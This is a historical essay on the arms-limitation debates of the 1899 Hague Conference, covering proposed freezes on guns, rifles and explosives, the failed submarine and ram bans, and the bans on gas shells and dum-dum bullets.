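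Some delegates also objected to the word "prohibition". They said that only each country's own laws could enforce a ban on inventing and building weapons, if at all, and that a ban on buying weapons abroad would infringe national sovereignty. The sovereignty objection was weak, because every treaty limits what a state may do, but enforcement was a real problem. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned only the use of explosive bullets, and an army can usually tell when an enemy is firing them. Russia wanted to save money, and a ban on use would have left governments free to stockpile new guns. The ban therefore had to cover purchases, which were harder to detect because states made them in peacetime, before any enemy faced the new guns.

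According to Anderson's *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*, Fisher, representing Britain, raised the further objection that a ban would oblige states to disclose the designs of their existing weapons and the composition of their explosives, which no country would do. Without that information, nobody could have shown that a later weapon was new.

Scheine answered the objection about sovereignty by saying that the ban would last only three or four years. He said arms in general were unlikely to change much in that time, and governments could use the pause to decide on a policy. This argument made the ban easier to accept but less useful, because if arms were unlikely to change much, the ban would prevent little new spending.

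### Limits on naval guns and armour

The naval subcommission did not want to vote on anything so indefinite and asked Scheine to say precisely which arms he meant. He began with naval guns and proposed limits for three or five years, with each power choosing when its own period would start:

- Ordinary guns would have a bore of no more than 17 inches.
- Rapid-firing guns would have a bore of no more than 8 inches.
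- No gun would be longer than 45 calibres.
- Muzzle velocity, the speed at which a shell leaves the gun, would not exceed 3,000 feet a second.

Holls prints the last figure as thirteen thousand feet, which must be a slip, since no gun of the period came anywhere near it.

Captain Mahan of the United States said that if the powers limited guns, they should also limit armour. Guns and armour had developed in competition, and if only armour kept improving, ships would eventually be able to withstand each other's fire. Scheine therefore added a limit of 14 inches on armour of the latest pattern from Krupp, the German steelmaker. Mahan agreed to consult his government but doubted that it would want to restrain inventions, especially in armour plate.

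While the delegates waited for instructions, Pephau proposed a compromise under which governments, for a certain time, would not radically transform existing types, as in the change from muzzle-loading to breech-loading guns, or increase the calibres already in use. His example weakens his earlier objection, because it shows that he could recognise a new type when the change was large enough. The leading navies had already switched to breech-loaders, and only the limit on calibre would have had much practical effect. The vote was tied at seven states each, with mostly small powers in favour and mostly large ones against.

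When some of the governments had replied, the subcommission voted on Scheine's own figures. Russia, Austria-Hungary, Sweden and Norway, Japan, the Netherlands, Romania and Siam voted for them, all on condition of unanimity. The United States, Germany and Italy voted against, so the seven votes lapsed. Hull does not list Britain on either side, but Holls writes that the British and American governments promptly rejected the plan by cable. Holls also says the answer was almost unanimously negative, which does not fit Hull's count.

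The British Admiralty had never taken the programme seriously. Anderson quotes letters from January 1899 in which George Goschen, the Admiralty's political head, told Salisbury that he found "absurdities & impossibilities in every line" of the Russian circular. Goschen presumed that every power would mainly try to make another appear responsible for the conference's inevitable collapse, and that Britain would have to act as if the proceedings were serious.

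### Would the limits have stopped the *Dreadnought*?

The *Dreadnought* of 1906 was the best-known new warship of the decade. A five-year agreement made in 1899 would probably have run out before Britain started building it, so suppose the powers had renewed Scheine's limits without changing them. The commonly published figures for the ship compare with those limits as follows:

| | Scheine's limit | HMS *Dreadnought* |
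|---|---|---|
| Bore of ordinary guns | 17 inches | 12 inches |
| Bore of rapid-firing guns | 8 inches | 3 inches |
| Length of guns | 45 calibres | 45 calibres (12-inch guns); 50 calibres (3-inch guns) |
| Muzzle velocity | 3,000 feet a second | About 2,725 feet a second (12-inch guns) |
| Thickest armour | 14 inches | 11 or 12 inches, depending on the source |

The *Dreadnought*'s main guns and armour fall within all the proposed limits. Its 3-inch guns, carried to drive off torpedo boats, are five calibres too long, but the Royal Navy already had a shorter 3-inch gun it could have fitted instead. The limits would therefore not have stopped Britain from building the ship. Pephau's compromise would not have done so either, because British battleships of the 1890s already carried 12-inch guns.

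The *Dreadnought* outclassed earlier battleships because it had ten heavy guns, where most of them had four, and steam turbines that drove it at 21 knots, which was very fast for a battleship. Scheine had set no limit on the number of guns, the engines or the size of the ship. He had tried to freeze the components of a warship, and the British built a new kind of ship from components he would have allowed. To prevent this, the powers would have had to limit the whole ship, as they did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches.

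The 17-inch limit was especially loose. It matched some of the largest guns afloat, which Italy had mounted in the 1880s. Navies had since given up such guns for smaller, faster-firing ones. The length limit was tighter, and the 50-calibre 12-inch guns that Britain fitted to battleships a few years after the *Dreadnought* would have exceeded it. Opponents of the plan in 1899 could not know which limits would matter, so an admiral had good reason to distrust all of them.

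### Powders and explosives

In the military subcommission, Gilinsky treated powders, which drive a projectile out of the gun, separately from high explosives, which burst it at the target. He asked the states not to adopt any powder more powerful than those in use.

Captain Crozier of the United States answered that banning more powerful powders could defeat Russia's aim of saving money. Powder burns into hot gas, which pushes the projectile along the barrel, and its power depends on the volume of the gas and the heat. A chemist might therefore invent a powder that produced more gas at a lower temperature. The ban would forbid it if it was more powerful than existing powders. But because it burned cooler, it would damage the barrel less and the rifle would last longer.

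The subcommission accepted this argument and voted unanimously to leave every state free to choose its own powder. Crozier had shown that a stronger powder might be cheaper, but not that stronger powders would usually save money. A new powder could also make existing guns obsolete. Hull suspected that the delegates had other reasons they did not mention.

Gilinsky then proposed a ban on high explosives more powerful than those in use. Nine states voted for it and twelve against. He also asked the states not to use mining shells, which carried a large explosive charge, in field artillery. Denmark changed sides, and that proposal failed by only one vote, with ten for and eleven against. Every great power except Russia voted against both proposals, so the ban on mining shells would have been ineffective even if one more state had changed sides and it had passed.

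The naval delegates also rejected the ban on new explosives. Mr Rolin, who represented Siam, objected that explosives were a special means of defence for small powers. He may have meant that a weak state can use them to damage a fleet it could never afford to match. Fisher and Pephau repeated the objections they had made to the ban on new guns. Scheine did not press the matter and instead proposed a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which had much more success.

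### Field guns

The new quick-firing field guns had prompted the Tsar's appeal. Gilinsky proposed that for an agreed period no state should change the type of field gun then in use in several armies. The French delegate pointed out that if countries with inferior guns could adopt the best existing type, the agreement would encourage them to buy it and so increase their expenses.

If countries with inferior guns could not catch up, the agreement would keep them inferior for as long as it lasted, and they would have no reason to sign. Russia had itself fallen behind. Unlike Kuropatkin's original scheme, Gilinsky's version would have let Russia buy the new guns and be sure that nobody would produce better ones for a few years. That would have protected its investment, but Russia would still have had to pay for the guns.

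The subcommission first voted on whether "backward" states should be allowed to catch up. The United States, Italy, Belgium, Serbia and Siam voted yes. The others abstained or voted on a different aspect of the question, and one delegate complained that nobody could tell the result. The president then put the Russian proposal itself to the vote, and every state voted against it except Russia and Bulgaria, which abstained. Gilinsky explained afterwards that he had not voted for his own proposal because the others thought it barred backward states from improving their guns, the opposite of what he intended. Holls, however, describes the rejected proposal as one that allowed such states to catch up. The near-unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of what the delegates thought of Gilinsky's actual plan, although the French objection would have applied to it.

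### Rifles

Gilinsky thought rifles would be easier, because all the armies already had rifles of much the same calibre and quality. He asked the states to keep their present type for an agreed period, with no general permission to catch up. They could improve it, but they could not alter it in its essentials or turn it into an automatic rifle. General Zuccari of Italy replied that existing rifles in fact differed a good deal, and Colonel Khuepach of Austria-Hungary said that even a slight improvement might change a rifle's type entirely. This was Pephau's objection again, and like Scheine, Gilinsky answered it with figures:

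- The rifle would weigh at least 4 kilograms.
- Its calibre would be at least 6.5 millimetres.
- The bullet would weigh at least a little over 10 grams.
- The muzzle velocity would not exceed 720 metres a second.
- The rifle would fire no more than 25 shots a minute.

Schwarzhoff, speaking for Germany, objected to the proposed limits one by one. He said a minimum weight was inhumane to the soldier who had to carry the rifle, though he admitted that armies would soon replace any weight saved with more ammunition. Six governments would have to change their existing weapons to meet the weight limits, which would cost them money even though the plan was meant to save it. Velocity depended on the powder at least as much as on the rifle, and the states had just agreed not to restrict powders. The rate of fire depended on the marksman's skill as well as the mechanism, and the proposal did not specify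 whether the limit applied to an average soldier or the best one.

His point about powders was the strongest. A state could have obeyed a limit on the rifle itself and still made it more deadly with a better cartridge. But this was an argument for limiting velocity directly, as Gilinsky proposed, since that limit would have covered faster cartridges as well as faster rifles. It would have had a real effect, because in 1903 Germany adopted a pointed bullet that left the rifle at nearly 880 metres a second, and other armies soon adopted fast pointed bullets too. Fourteen states voted against Gilinsky's figures. Russia, the Netherlands, Persia and Bulgaria voted for them, and France and Romania abstained.

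General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands had expected this defeat and prepared a simpler plan. His plan would limit the powers to their present rifles for five years, and they could make improvements only if the type and calibre stayed the same. Schwarzhoff objected that the plan did not define a permissible improvement. A state that wanted to keep its word would have to describe each doubtful change to the other powers and ask their consent, which he considered impossible. The vote was ten to ten, with one abstention.

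Den Beer Poortugael tried again at the next sitting, this time allowing every state to adopt the best existing rifle and improve on it. He said that armies sometimes changed a weapon three or four times before using it, and he begged the delegates to halt this competition, if only for a while. He defended Russia's motives by pointing out that it had a 7.62-millimetre rifle, while neighbouring Sweden, Norway and Romania had better 6.5-millimetre ones. If the conference could not agree on even this small saving, he warned, revolutionaries would tell the people that their governments were insincere.

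The debate then turned to costs. Schwarzhoff predicted that states would pay twice, first for improvements during the five years and then for a completely new rifle at the end. Den Beer Poortugael answered that improvements usually cost little, while a complete change of rifle was far more expensive because an army needed three rifles for each man. He estimated the cost for 500,000 infantrymen at $15 million, or $10 a rifle. His argument was stronger as long as improvements stayed small. But Schwarzhoff also argued that slight though expensive changes could make a rifle so much better that every other army would have to copy them, and the plan did nothing to prevent that.

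General Sir John Ardagh of Britain pointed out that a state could cheat by making a new rifle in its own arsenals and handing it out only when war began. The Russians said that good faith and public opinion would prevent this. The time needed for production gives them some support. A state making 1,000 rifles a day for 300 days a year would need a year and eight months to arm 500,000 men, and thousands of workers would know about it. Schwarzhoff thought honest disagreement was the greater danger, because two governments could both believe they were keeping the agreement and still differ over whether a change was an improvement or a new type.

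This time ten states voted in favour, Germany, Italy and Britain voted against, and eight states abstained. Five of the abstaining states had no instructions. When the proposal reached the full First Commission, the United States, Austria-Hungary, France, Japan and Turkey joined the opposition. That left, at best, ten states in favour and eight against, with every great power except Russia opposed.

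The states also voted separately on automatic rifles. No army had yet adopted one, so this would have been a true advance ban, and the weapon was much easier to define than an improved rifle. Belgium, Denmark, Spain, the Netherlands, Persia, Russia, Siam, Switzerland and Bulgaria voted for the ban. Germany, the United States, Austria-Hungary, Britain, Italy, and Sweden and Norway voted against. Six others abstained, including France and Japan. Crozier, whom Holls quotes, considered the vote a fair test of how governments regarded inventions that were known but that no army had adopted. Russia was the only great power willing to give up automatic rifles. This suggests that vague wording was not the main obstacle, and that the other great powers wanted to remain free to adopt even a clearly defined weapon. Automatic rifles spread much more slowly than the great powers may have expected, and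 the United States did not make one its standard infantry weapon until 1936.

### The case for leaving inventors alone

Fisher made several arguments against the proposal that had nothing to do with definitions. He told the naval delegates that every country wanted the best arms it could get, and that better arms shortened wars and helped to prevent them. He also argued that limits on new weapons would endanger civilised peoples in wars with "less civilized nations or savage tribes". Anderson found that Fisher took this last argument almost word for word from a paper the Admiralty had sent to the Foreign Office, and did not explain how the danger would arise.

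It is hard to see how a freeze would have hurt the European powers in their wars in Africa and Asia. They already had much better weapons than most of their opponents there, and would have kept that advantage for as long as those opponents could not buy or make weapons as good. Fisher did have a point about the form of the ban, however. States could not limit a ban on acquiring a weapon to wars among themselves, as they had limited the 1868 ban on using one, because a gun that a state had never bought would not be available for any war.

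Although he later fought hard for the rifle freeze, Den Beer Poortugael raised an economic objection to this proposal. He told the military subcommission that an invention might save money instead of costing more, but added that the Netherlands would gladly join an agreement if the others could reach one. A cheaper weapon is an exception to the Russian argument, though it helps a government little if its rivals spend their savings on more weapons.

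The secretary of state, John Hay, had instructed the American delegates to be sceptical. In the passage that Hull quotes, Hay doubted that making wars less destructive would make them rarer, because he thought history plainly showed that periods of peace had grown longer as war became more costly and destructive. He also questioned the wisdom of "restraining the inventive genius of our people" in devising means of defence, and doubted that such an agreement would work, given the temptations that men and nations face in a conflict.

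Hay's reading of history has the same weakness as the War Office's figures for centuries of war and peace. His doubt that states would keep their word is more persuasive, but it applies better to a ban on use than to a freeze on acquisition. A government losing a war can break its promise not to fire a shell it already has, but it cannot quickly equip its army with a rifle it has never made. A real freeze might therefore have held up better in wartime than a ban on use, if the powers could have found a way to check compliance in peacetime.

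Crozier followed the instructions early in the rifle debate. He said the United States did not want to restrict itself regarding new inventions that made weapons more efficient, although it had no plans at the time to change its small arms. In their final report, he and his colleagues wrote that they had approached the whole subject with much doubt.

The broadest proposal, a ban on new means of destruction that depended on chemistry or electricity, reached the First Commission late and received almost no attention. The military subcommission had declined to discuss it because it was not in the Russian programme. Gilinsky supported it in the full commission, saying that Russia considered the existing methods of making war sufficient. Schwarzhoff agreed that they were sufficient, but he did not want states to commit in advance to ignoring more humane methods that someone might invent. The commission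 accepted his argument and dropped the question without a vote.

The commission also voted unanimously to refer the limits on rifles and naval guns to the governments for further study, and the full conference agreed. Russia's programme for the Second Conference left out new firearms.

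## The proposal to ban submarines and warships with rams

In point 4 of its programme, Russia asked the naval powers to give up submarines and rams. In 1899 submarines could barely operate away from the coast, while most battleships had a ram. Within twenty years submarines had come close to defeating Britain, and navies had stopped building rams into new battleships.

Russia proposed banning the construction of warships with rams but only the use of submarines, so a navy could have kept submarines in port without violating the agreement.

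### What submarines could do in 1899

France had gone furthest with submarines. In 1888 it launched its first modern one, the *Gymnote*, a 30-ton, five-man boat that ran entirely on batteries. The much larger *Gustave Zédé* followed in 1893. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, its 720 battery cells were too heavy and badly designed, and after an accident the navy had to accept much less power than planned. Fighting Ships of the World's *Gustave Zédé submarine (1898)* lists a crew of 19, one torpedo tube and three torpedoes.

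The American submarine of the period was the *Holland*, which the Irish-born inventor John Holland built at private expense. The *Army and Navy Journal* of 11 November 1899, reprinted in theleansubmariner's *1899* (2018), reported on its trial. The US Navy bought the boat in April 1900.

The table gives speeds in knots (nautical miles an hour) and ranges in nautical miles. The figures for the *Gymnote* come from Navypedia, and those for the *Holland* are approximate. Some references give the *Gustave Zédé* about twice the range shown.

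| | Speed on the surface | Speed submerged | Range on the surface | Range submerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gymnote* | 7.3 | 4.3 | 65 | 25 |
| *Gustave Zédé* | 9.2 | 6.5 | 85 | 55 |
| *Holland* | 6 | 5.5 | 200 | 30 |

The *Gustave Zédé* could cover 55 miles under water only at 4.5 knots, which took about twelve hours. A battleship of the time could steam at 16 knots or more, so a submarine had little chance of catching one and had to wait for it to come close. On the surface, the *Gustave Zédé* could have travelled the 70-odd miles from Cherbourg to Portsmouth, but not back. *French Submarine Boats*, published in the British trade journal *The Engineer* in October 1899, made this criticism and observed that enthusiasm for the boat had cooled once people recognised how much its small range limited its use.

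Enthusiasm for submarines was at its height when the Russian programme came out. In January 1899 the *Gustave Zédé* travelled the 41 miles from Toulon to Marseilles. On 11 January, the date of Muraviev's second circular, a cable printed in the Poverty Bay Herald as *Submarine Navigation* added that France was building another boat to travel under water "for an indefinite period". No submarine could do that until nuclear power arrived in the 1950s.

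Russia was thus asking its ally France to give up a weapon that the French public had just begun to admire. A Dutch newspaper report of 17 January, translated in warshipsresearch's *Russian proposal to bannish submarines and the French response* (2021), said that relations between the two countries had cooled since the proposal. It also said that the Russian letter had arrived on the same day that the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* opened a national campaign for a second submarine.

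French engineers were already working on the problem of range. In 1896 the navy had asked for a boat that could go 100 miles on the surface at 12 knots and 10 miles submerged at 8 knots. Covert Shores' *Narval Submarine* describes the winner among 19 designs, Maxime Laubeuf's *Narval*, which had a steam engine for the surface and batteries for diving. The engine could also recharge the batteries at sea, so such a boat could keep diving as long as its fuel lasted, and its designers could increase its range with more fuel and a better engine. The *Narval* was launched in October 1899, three months after the conference closed.

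### The submarine debate

Van Karnebeek of the Netherlands, who chaired the naval subcommission, opened the debate by saying that if one nation adopted these "terrible engines of war", all the others should be free to use them too. According to Hull, the delegates of Britain, Germany, Russia, Japan, Italy and Denmark said that their countries would vote for the ban only if every other state did. Captain Mahan wanted to leave the United States entirely free to use submarines, but said he would wait to hear the other delegates.

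France refused to ban submarines, arguing that they were eminently defensive weapons. The Austro-Hungarian delegate wanted to allow submarines to defend ports and anchorages. The delegates of the Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway agreed with the French and added that the submarine was the rightful weapon of small and weak states.

The British Admiralty agreed with them that a ban would benefit the stronger navies. Captain Reginald Custance, its director of naval intelligence, attacked nearly every item in the Russian programme in a memorandum of May 1899, but he supported this one. In a passage that Anderson quotes, he called the submarine "the arm of the weaker navy". He wrote that Britain would gain from a ban on submarines, and on mines and torpedoes of every kind, because its blockades would become much more effective. In his view, steam had given the stronger navy an advantage,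 and mines and torpedoes had since removed it.

A blockading fleet had to keep ships near the enemy's ports for weeks, where even a slow submarine with a range of 50 miles could reach them. The submarine's limitations in 1899 therefore mattered less to France, which expected the Royal Navy to come to its coast in a war, than to a country that wanted to attack a foreign coast. France and Britain both understood this, so better information about submarines would not have brought them closer to agreement. A ban would have been a concession from the weaker navies to the strongest one, and nobody had offered the weaker navies anything in return.

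### The vote of ten to nine

In the First Commission, ten states voted for the Russian proposal and nine voted against it. Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and Romania voted for it on condition of unanimity, while Greece, Persia, Siam, Bulgaria and apparently Belgium voted for it outright. The United States, France, Austria-Hungary, Spain, Portugal, Turkey, Denmark, the Netherlands, and Sweden and Norway voted against it. Russia abstained on its own proposal, along with Serbia and Switzerland.

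Denmark and Siam had changed their positions since the subcommission. Denmark, which had been willing to join a unanimous ban, now voted against one. Siam, which had defended submarines as a weapon of the weak, voted to ban them.

The nine votes against voided the five conditional ones, leaving about five states willing to bind themselves. None of these states was building submarines, so a treaty among them would not have stopped any construction. The conference therefore passed no resolution on submarines. It also did not refer them to the governments for further study, as it did with rifles and naval guns.

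Britain's conditional vote was probably sincere, even though France had already announced its refusal. Custance had recommended the ban in an internal paper, where he had no reason to pretend, and Anderson found that the Admiralty entirely approved of Fisher's efforts to get it adopted. No comparable evidence shows what Germany would have done if France had accepted the ban.

### The ram debate

The ram owed its reputation mostly to the Battle of Lissa in 1866, where the Austrian flagship rammed the Italian ironclad *Re d'Italia*, which sank within minutes. Guns of that period often failed to pierce armour, but a ram struck below the waterline, where a ship had little protection. For the next thirty years naval architects gave most large warships a projecting bow for ramming.

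The delegates first objected to the wording. They argued that the ban could not apply to ships already built, under construction or under contract. Because a battleship could serve for twenty years or more, this exemption could have kept ships with rams in service until about 1920. They also said that the ban could not fairly apply to a ship that had no ram but whose bow was strong enough to give and withstand a blow. A shipbuilder could thus have left off the ram, strengthened the bow, and still produced a ship that could sink another by running into it.

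Captain Hjulhammar of Sweden and Norway said that abolishing the ram while keeping the torpedo boat would do little for humanity. He also thought the ram was useful against transports landing troops, which mattered to a country with a long coast. De Bille of Denmark argued that the ram gave small ships their only chance of defeating large ones.

De Bille's claim was already doubtful in 1899. To ram an enemy, a small ship had to cross the whole range of the enemy's guns and then hit a target that was trying to avoid it. A torpedo boat could attack the same target from several hundred yards away, and the Danish navy had torpedo boats. Hjulhammar had the better argument, and torpedoes went on to kill far more people than rams had.

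In the full commission, France, Greece, Siam and Bulgaria voted unconditionally for the ban on warships with rams. The United States, Britain, Italy, Japan, Persia, the Netherlands and Romania voted for it on condition that the vote was unanimous. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, Spain, Portugal, Turkey, and Sweden and Norway voted against. Russia again abstained, as did Belgium, Serbia and Switzerland. The majority of eleven to seven was larger than the one for the submarine ban, but the seven conditional votes lapsed because the vote was not unanimous. Holls blames only Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, and Sweden and Norway for preventing unanimity, and omits Spain, Portugal and Turkey.

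The United States and France opposed the ban on submarines, but France supported the ban on rams without conditions, and the United States would have joined it if every other country had. This contradicts Anderson, who writes that the two countries led the opposition to both bans. Germany took the opposite position from France on each ban.

Captain Scheine then proposed that navies should at least cover their rams in peacetime, to make collisions less dangerous. Since Lissa, ramming had probably killed more sailors in accidents than in battle. In 1878 the German ironclad *König Wilhelm* accidentally rammed and sank the *Grosser Kurfürst*, killing more than 250 men. In 1893 HMS *Camperdown* did the same to HMS *Victoria* during an exercise off Lebanon, and 358 men died.

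Some delegates answered that nobody had yet developed a good way of covering a ram. Mahan and others also argued that the subcommission had no authority to deal with the subject. The subcommission passed the question to the full commission, which did nothing. The proposal was perhaps the least demanding request Russia made at the conference. It would not have weakened any navy in wartime, as long as crews could remove the covers quickly, and it might have saved lives.

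### Submarines in the First World War

By 1914 diesel engines had solved the problem of range, and Germany's newest submarines could travel more than 7,000 miles on the surface. On 22 September 1914 an older boat, *U-9*, sank three British cruisers off the Dutch coast in less than two hours, killing about 1,450 men.

Nobody in Hull's account of the 1899 debate mentioned merchant shipping, to which German submarines later did their greatest damage. At first submarine commanders often stopped a ship and gave the crew five or ten minutes to get into the boats before sinking it. Waiting on the surface exposed the submarine to attack, and German admirals pressed for permission to sink ships without warning. Their government allowed this for a time in 1916, stopped after American protests, and allowed it again in February 1917.

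That April, submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The British Naval Staff later wrote that between then and December the navy was fighting "for the life of the nation". In late 1917 the submarines based in Flanders alone were sinking about 20 ships a month. Losses fell as Britain gathered its merchant ships into convoys protected by warships. By the usual estimates, German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships during the war, totaling nearly 13 million tons, and Germany lost 178 submarines.

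Custance's forecast was the best of those made in 1899. Germany had the weaker navy, and submarines and mines were a large part of why Britain closed off the North Sea from a distance instead of trying to blockade German ports at close range. But Custance had considered only what submarines would do to British blockades, and the greater danger turned out to be a submarine blockade of Britain, which imported much of its food.

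Austria-Hungary had wanted submarines to protect its harbours, and they did help to keep the stronger French fleet away from its coast. An Austro-Hungarian submarine damaged the French battleship *Jean Bart* in December 1914, and another sank the cruiser *Léon Gambetta* four months later, killing nearly 700 men. The French delegates had been right that submarines were useful for defence, but had not foreseen how easily a navy could use them for attack once their range increased.

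The small states were also partly right. Submarines were cheap enough for them to buy, and the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Denmark all did so before the First World War. All four stayed neutral, so their submarines were never tested against an invader, but they were still vulnerable to other countries' submarines. Norway, which had separated from Sweden in 1905, lost about half its merchant fleet, mostly to German submarines and mines.

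In 1899 Germany voted for a conditional ban on submarines, which later gave it its best chance of defeating Britain. But its submarine campaign helped bring the United States into the First World War, so a ban might not have left Germany worse off. Mahan had wanted to keep the United States free to use submarines. In the Second World War, American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage lost by Japan, which had also voted for the conditional ban.

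Britain proposed abolishing submarines again at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. France once more replied that it needed them to defend its coast, and now its colonies as well. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, notes that governments discussed the question from the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 until 1935 without reaching a lasting agreement to abolish submarines or limit their use.

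### The end of the ram

Longer-ranged guns and torpedoes made the ram useless against other large warships, because fleets no longer came close enough to use it. Navies gradually dropped it from their battleships, mostly in the ten years after 1906. An exact date is hard to give, since some designers kept the projecting shape because it helped a ship move through the water. The *Dreadnought* still had such a bow. Delegates had raised much the same difficulty in 1899, when they asked how a treaty could distinguish a ram from a strong bow.

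The failure to ban the ram made little difference to the states on either side of the vote. But ramming had one later use that nobody at The Hague seems to have foreseen. Ships could easily sink a submarine on or near the surface by running into it, and during the First World War Britain built patrol boats with hardened steel bows for that purpose. In March 1915 the *Dreadnought* rammed and sank the German submarine *U-29*. The submarine's captain, Otto Weddigen, had commanded *U-9* when it sank the three cruisers.

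## The bans on gas shells and expanding bullets

The First Conference banned gas shells and expanding bullets with no expiry date. Neither weapon appeared in the Russian programme. The ban on gas shells came before any army had used them. The British army was already using expanding bullets, but hardly any other army was, so most governments could renounce them without changing their equipment.

### Scheine's gas proposal

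Instead of pressing his proposal to ban new explosives, Captain Scheine proposed a ban on projectiles whose explosives spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary objected that all explosives contain more or less harmful gas. Scheine replied that he meant only shells made to spread such gas, not shells that produced it incidentally. The British lyddite shell, for example, gave off choking fumes when it burst, but it would remain legal because its purpose was to blow things up.

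The final wording was narrower still. Hull translates it as a ban on projectiles "the object of which" is to diffuse the gases, but the International Committee of the Red Cross's English text, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, has "the sole object". A shell that held both gas and shrapnel might have been illegal under Hull's version, but under the Red Cross text a government could defend it by pointing to the shrapnel.

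Delegates from six countries, including Britain and France, spoke for the ban on gas shells. They compared gas to the poisoning of drinking water and said death by asphyxiation was crueller than death from a bullet. They also warned that gas shells fired into a besieged city would kill more civilians than ordinary shells. Only the United States voted against it.

### Mahan's three reasons

Captain Mahan had his reasons entered in the minutes and later repeated them to his government:

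1. Nobody had a gas shell in practical use or had tested one adequately. The delegates could not know whether it would be decisive in battle, or whether it would injure men more than was necessary to disable them.
2. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and armed forces now used both without scruple.
3. It was illogical to be tender about asphyxiating men when everyone accepted that a torpedo could sink an ironclad at midnight and leave four or five hundred men to drown.

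Mahan also made the more self-interested argument that the United States might have to fight in future and should not hastily give up "means which later on might be usefully employed", according to the minutes quoted by Benjamin Duerr, a political scientist and legal scholar.

His first reason was a good argument against a permanent ban. The delegates knew just as little about bombing from the air, and they limited that ban to five years. But an army that has tested a weapon and found that it works has a reason to keep it, so waiting for tests makes a ban harder to agree on. His second reason was true of firearms, but the supporters had compared gas shells to poisoned wells, which armies had not come to accept.

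White, the head of Mahan's delegation, thought the reply to Mahan's third argument had force. The reply was that gas bombs might kill vast numbers of people in towns, including women and children, whereas navies used torpedoes only against military and naval forces. This was a fair answer in 1899, though submarines later torpedoed thousands of merchant ships. Mahan could have made a stronger comparison with ordinary artillery, which already killed civilians in besieged towns. White wrote in his diary that he was not satisfied with the American position and hoped his country would eventually join the majority.

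When the question reached the First Commission, van Karnebeek of the Netherlands appealed to the Americans to make the vote unanimous. He said six of the states in favour had made their votes conditional on unanimity. Mahan answered that he could not change a vote based on principle. Of the states with conditional votes, only Britain then withdrew its support.

### The dum-dum bullet

A typical army rifle bullet of the 1890s had a soft lead core inside a jacket of harder metal. In the dum-dum, which the British made at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta, the jacket left the tip of the core bare. The lead flattened when it hit a man, which widened the wound and slowed the bullet, so more of its energy went into his body.

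The British had designed their expanding bullet to make up for a reduction in calibre. Their old Martini-Henry rifle fired a 0.45-inch bullet, which had about 2.2 times the cross-sectional area of the 0.303-inch bullet fired by its replacement, the Lee-Metford. Veterans of the Chitral campaign of 1895, on India's north-western frontier, complained that the smaller bullet did not stop determined attackers. A 0.303-inch bullet that widened by half on impact would be about as broad as the old one.

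Colonel Künzli of Switzerland raised the subject of expanding bullets in the military subcommission, and General den Beer Poortugael said that the Dutch government had instructed him to demand a formal ban. He described a bullet that made a small hole going in and an enormous one coming out. He argued that it was enough to put a soldier out of service for a time without mutilating him.

Colonel Gilinsky of Russia supplied most of the final wording, which prohibited bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard jacket does not cover the whole core or has incisions. A soldier could therefore check a cartridge by looking at it, which would not have been possible under a general rule against cruel bullets.

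### Ardagh's defence

General Sir John Ardagh cast Britain's vote against the ban and defended the dum-dum as a weapon for colonial war. He said that a civilised soldier wounded by a small bullet would go to an ambulance, but a "savage" with two or three such wounds would keep coming. Ardagh added that before anyone had time to explain to this man that he was violating the decisions of the Hague conference, "he cuts off your head".

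Arthur Raffalovich of Russia called this distinction between enemies contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age, since both kinds were men and deserved the same treatment. Beernaert, who was presiding, agreed that the rules should treat them alike. The subcommission voted 19 to 1 for the ban. Austria-Hungary abstained because it had just proposed a broader ban on needlessly cruel bullets.

In the full commission, Ardagh offered evidence that small bullets did not reliably stop men. In one of Britain's small wars in India, he said, a man shot through by five Lee-Metford bullets had walked a considerable distance to a British hospital. He added that after the battle of Omdurman in Sudan, in 1898, most of the wounded enemy soldiers who had escaped had wounds from small British bullets, while the larger bullets of the Egyptian troops had stopped their targets.

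The evidence from Omdurman is weak. The men who escaped were by definition those whom no bullet had stopped, and Ardagh did not say how many others the small bullets had killed. The Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 10,000 men that day, many of them with artillery and machine guns, and lost about 50, so it did not lack stopping power. Chas (2026) also writes in *Against the laws of humanity* that the British used expanding bullets in Sudan in 1898. If expanding bullets had hit some of the men who escaped, Ardagh's example would count against the bullets he was defending.

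Captain Crozier of the United States proposed a general ban on bullets that caused wounds beyond what was needed to put a man out of action at once. Several delegations answered that this was too vague to be effective. Crozier then made three objections to the specific ban before the full conference:

- Armies might one day adopt much smaller rifles, and might need bullets that expanded in a regular way to the size of a larger calibre.
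- If states banned expansion, inventors might find a crueller way to increase a bullet's shock.
- The conference was condemning a bullet that a civilised army used, without hearing any evidence against it.

Crozier's supporters wanted the conference to vote on his text first, as an amendment. Opponents said it was a new proposal, and they won the vote 17 to 8. The conference then adopted the original ban by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

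### Humanity or rivalry with Britain

Much of the concern about wounds was genuine and extended well beyond the conference. *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (2022), by Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, attributes the ban largely to a media spectacle about the dum-dum's use in British colonial warfare and the ghastly wounds it caused. German surgeons contributed to the spectacle. Paul von Bruns of Tübingen fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published the results. A colleague, Friedrich von Esmarch, then appealed to the delegates for a ban. But Esmarch thought such bullets were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians", so his concern was mainly for European soldiers.

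British critics replied that von Bruns had tested the wrong bullet. According to the surgeon Sir Alexander Ogston, von Bruns had used soft-nosed German Mauser bullets, which were too unlike the dum-dum to show its effects. Ardagh made the same complaint at The Hague. He did not mention that Britain was also making expanding bullets at home, some with effects much like those of the Tübingen bullet.

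The argument that rivalry with Britain motivated the ban on expanding bullets rests on the delegates' choice of weapon. Ogston argued that all modern rifle bullets caused terrible wounds, mainly because of their speed and weight. Chas adds that machine guns, mines and high-explosive shells had also made armies deadlier, but that people associated expanding bullets in particular with the British Empire. Most other governments gave up little to achieve the ban.

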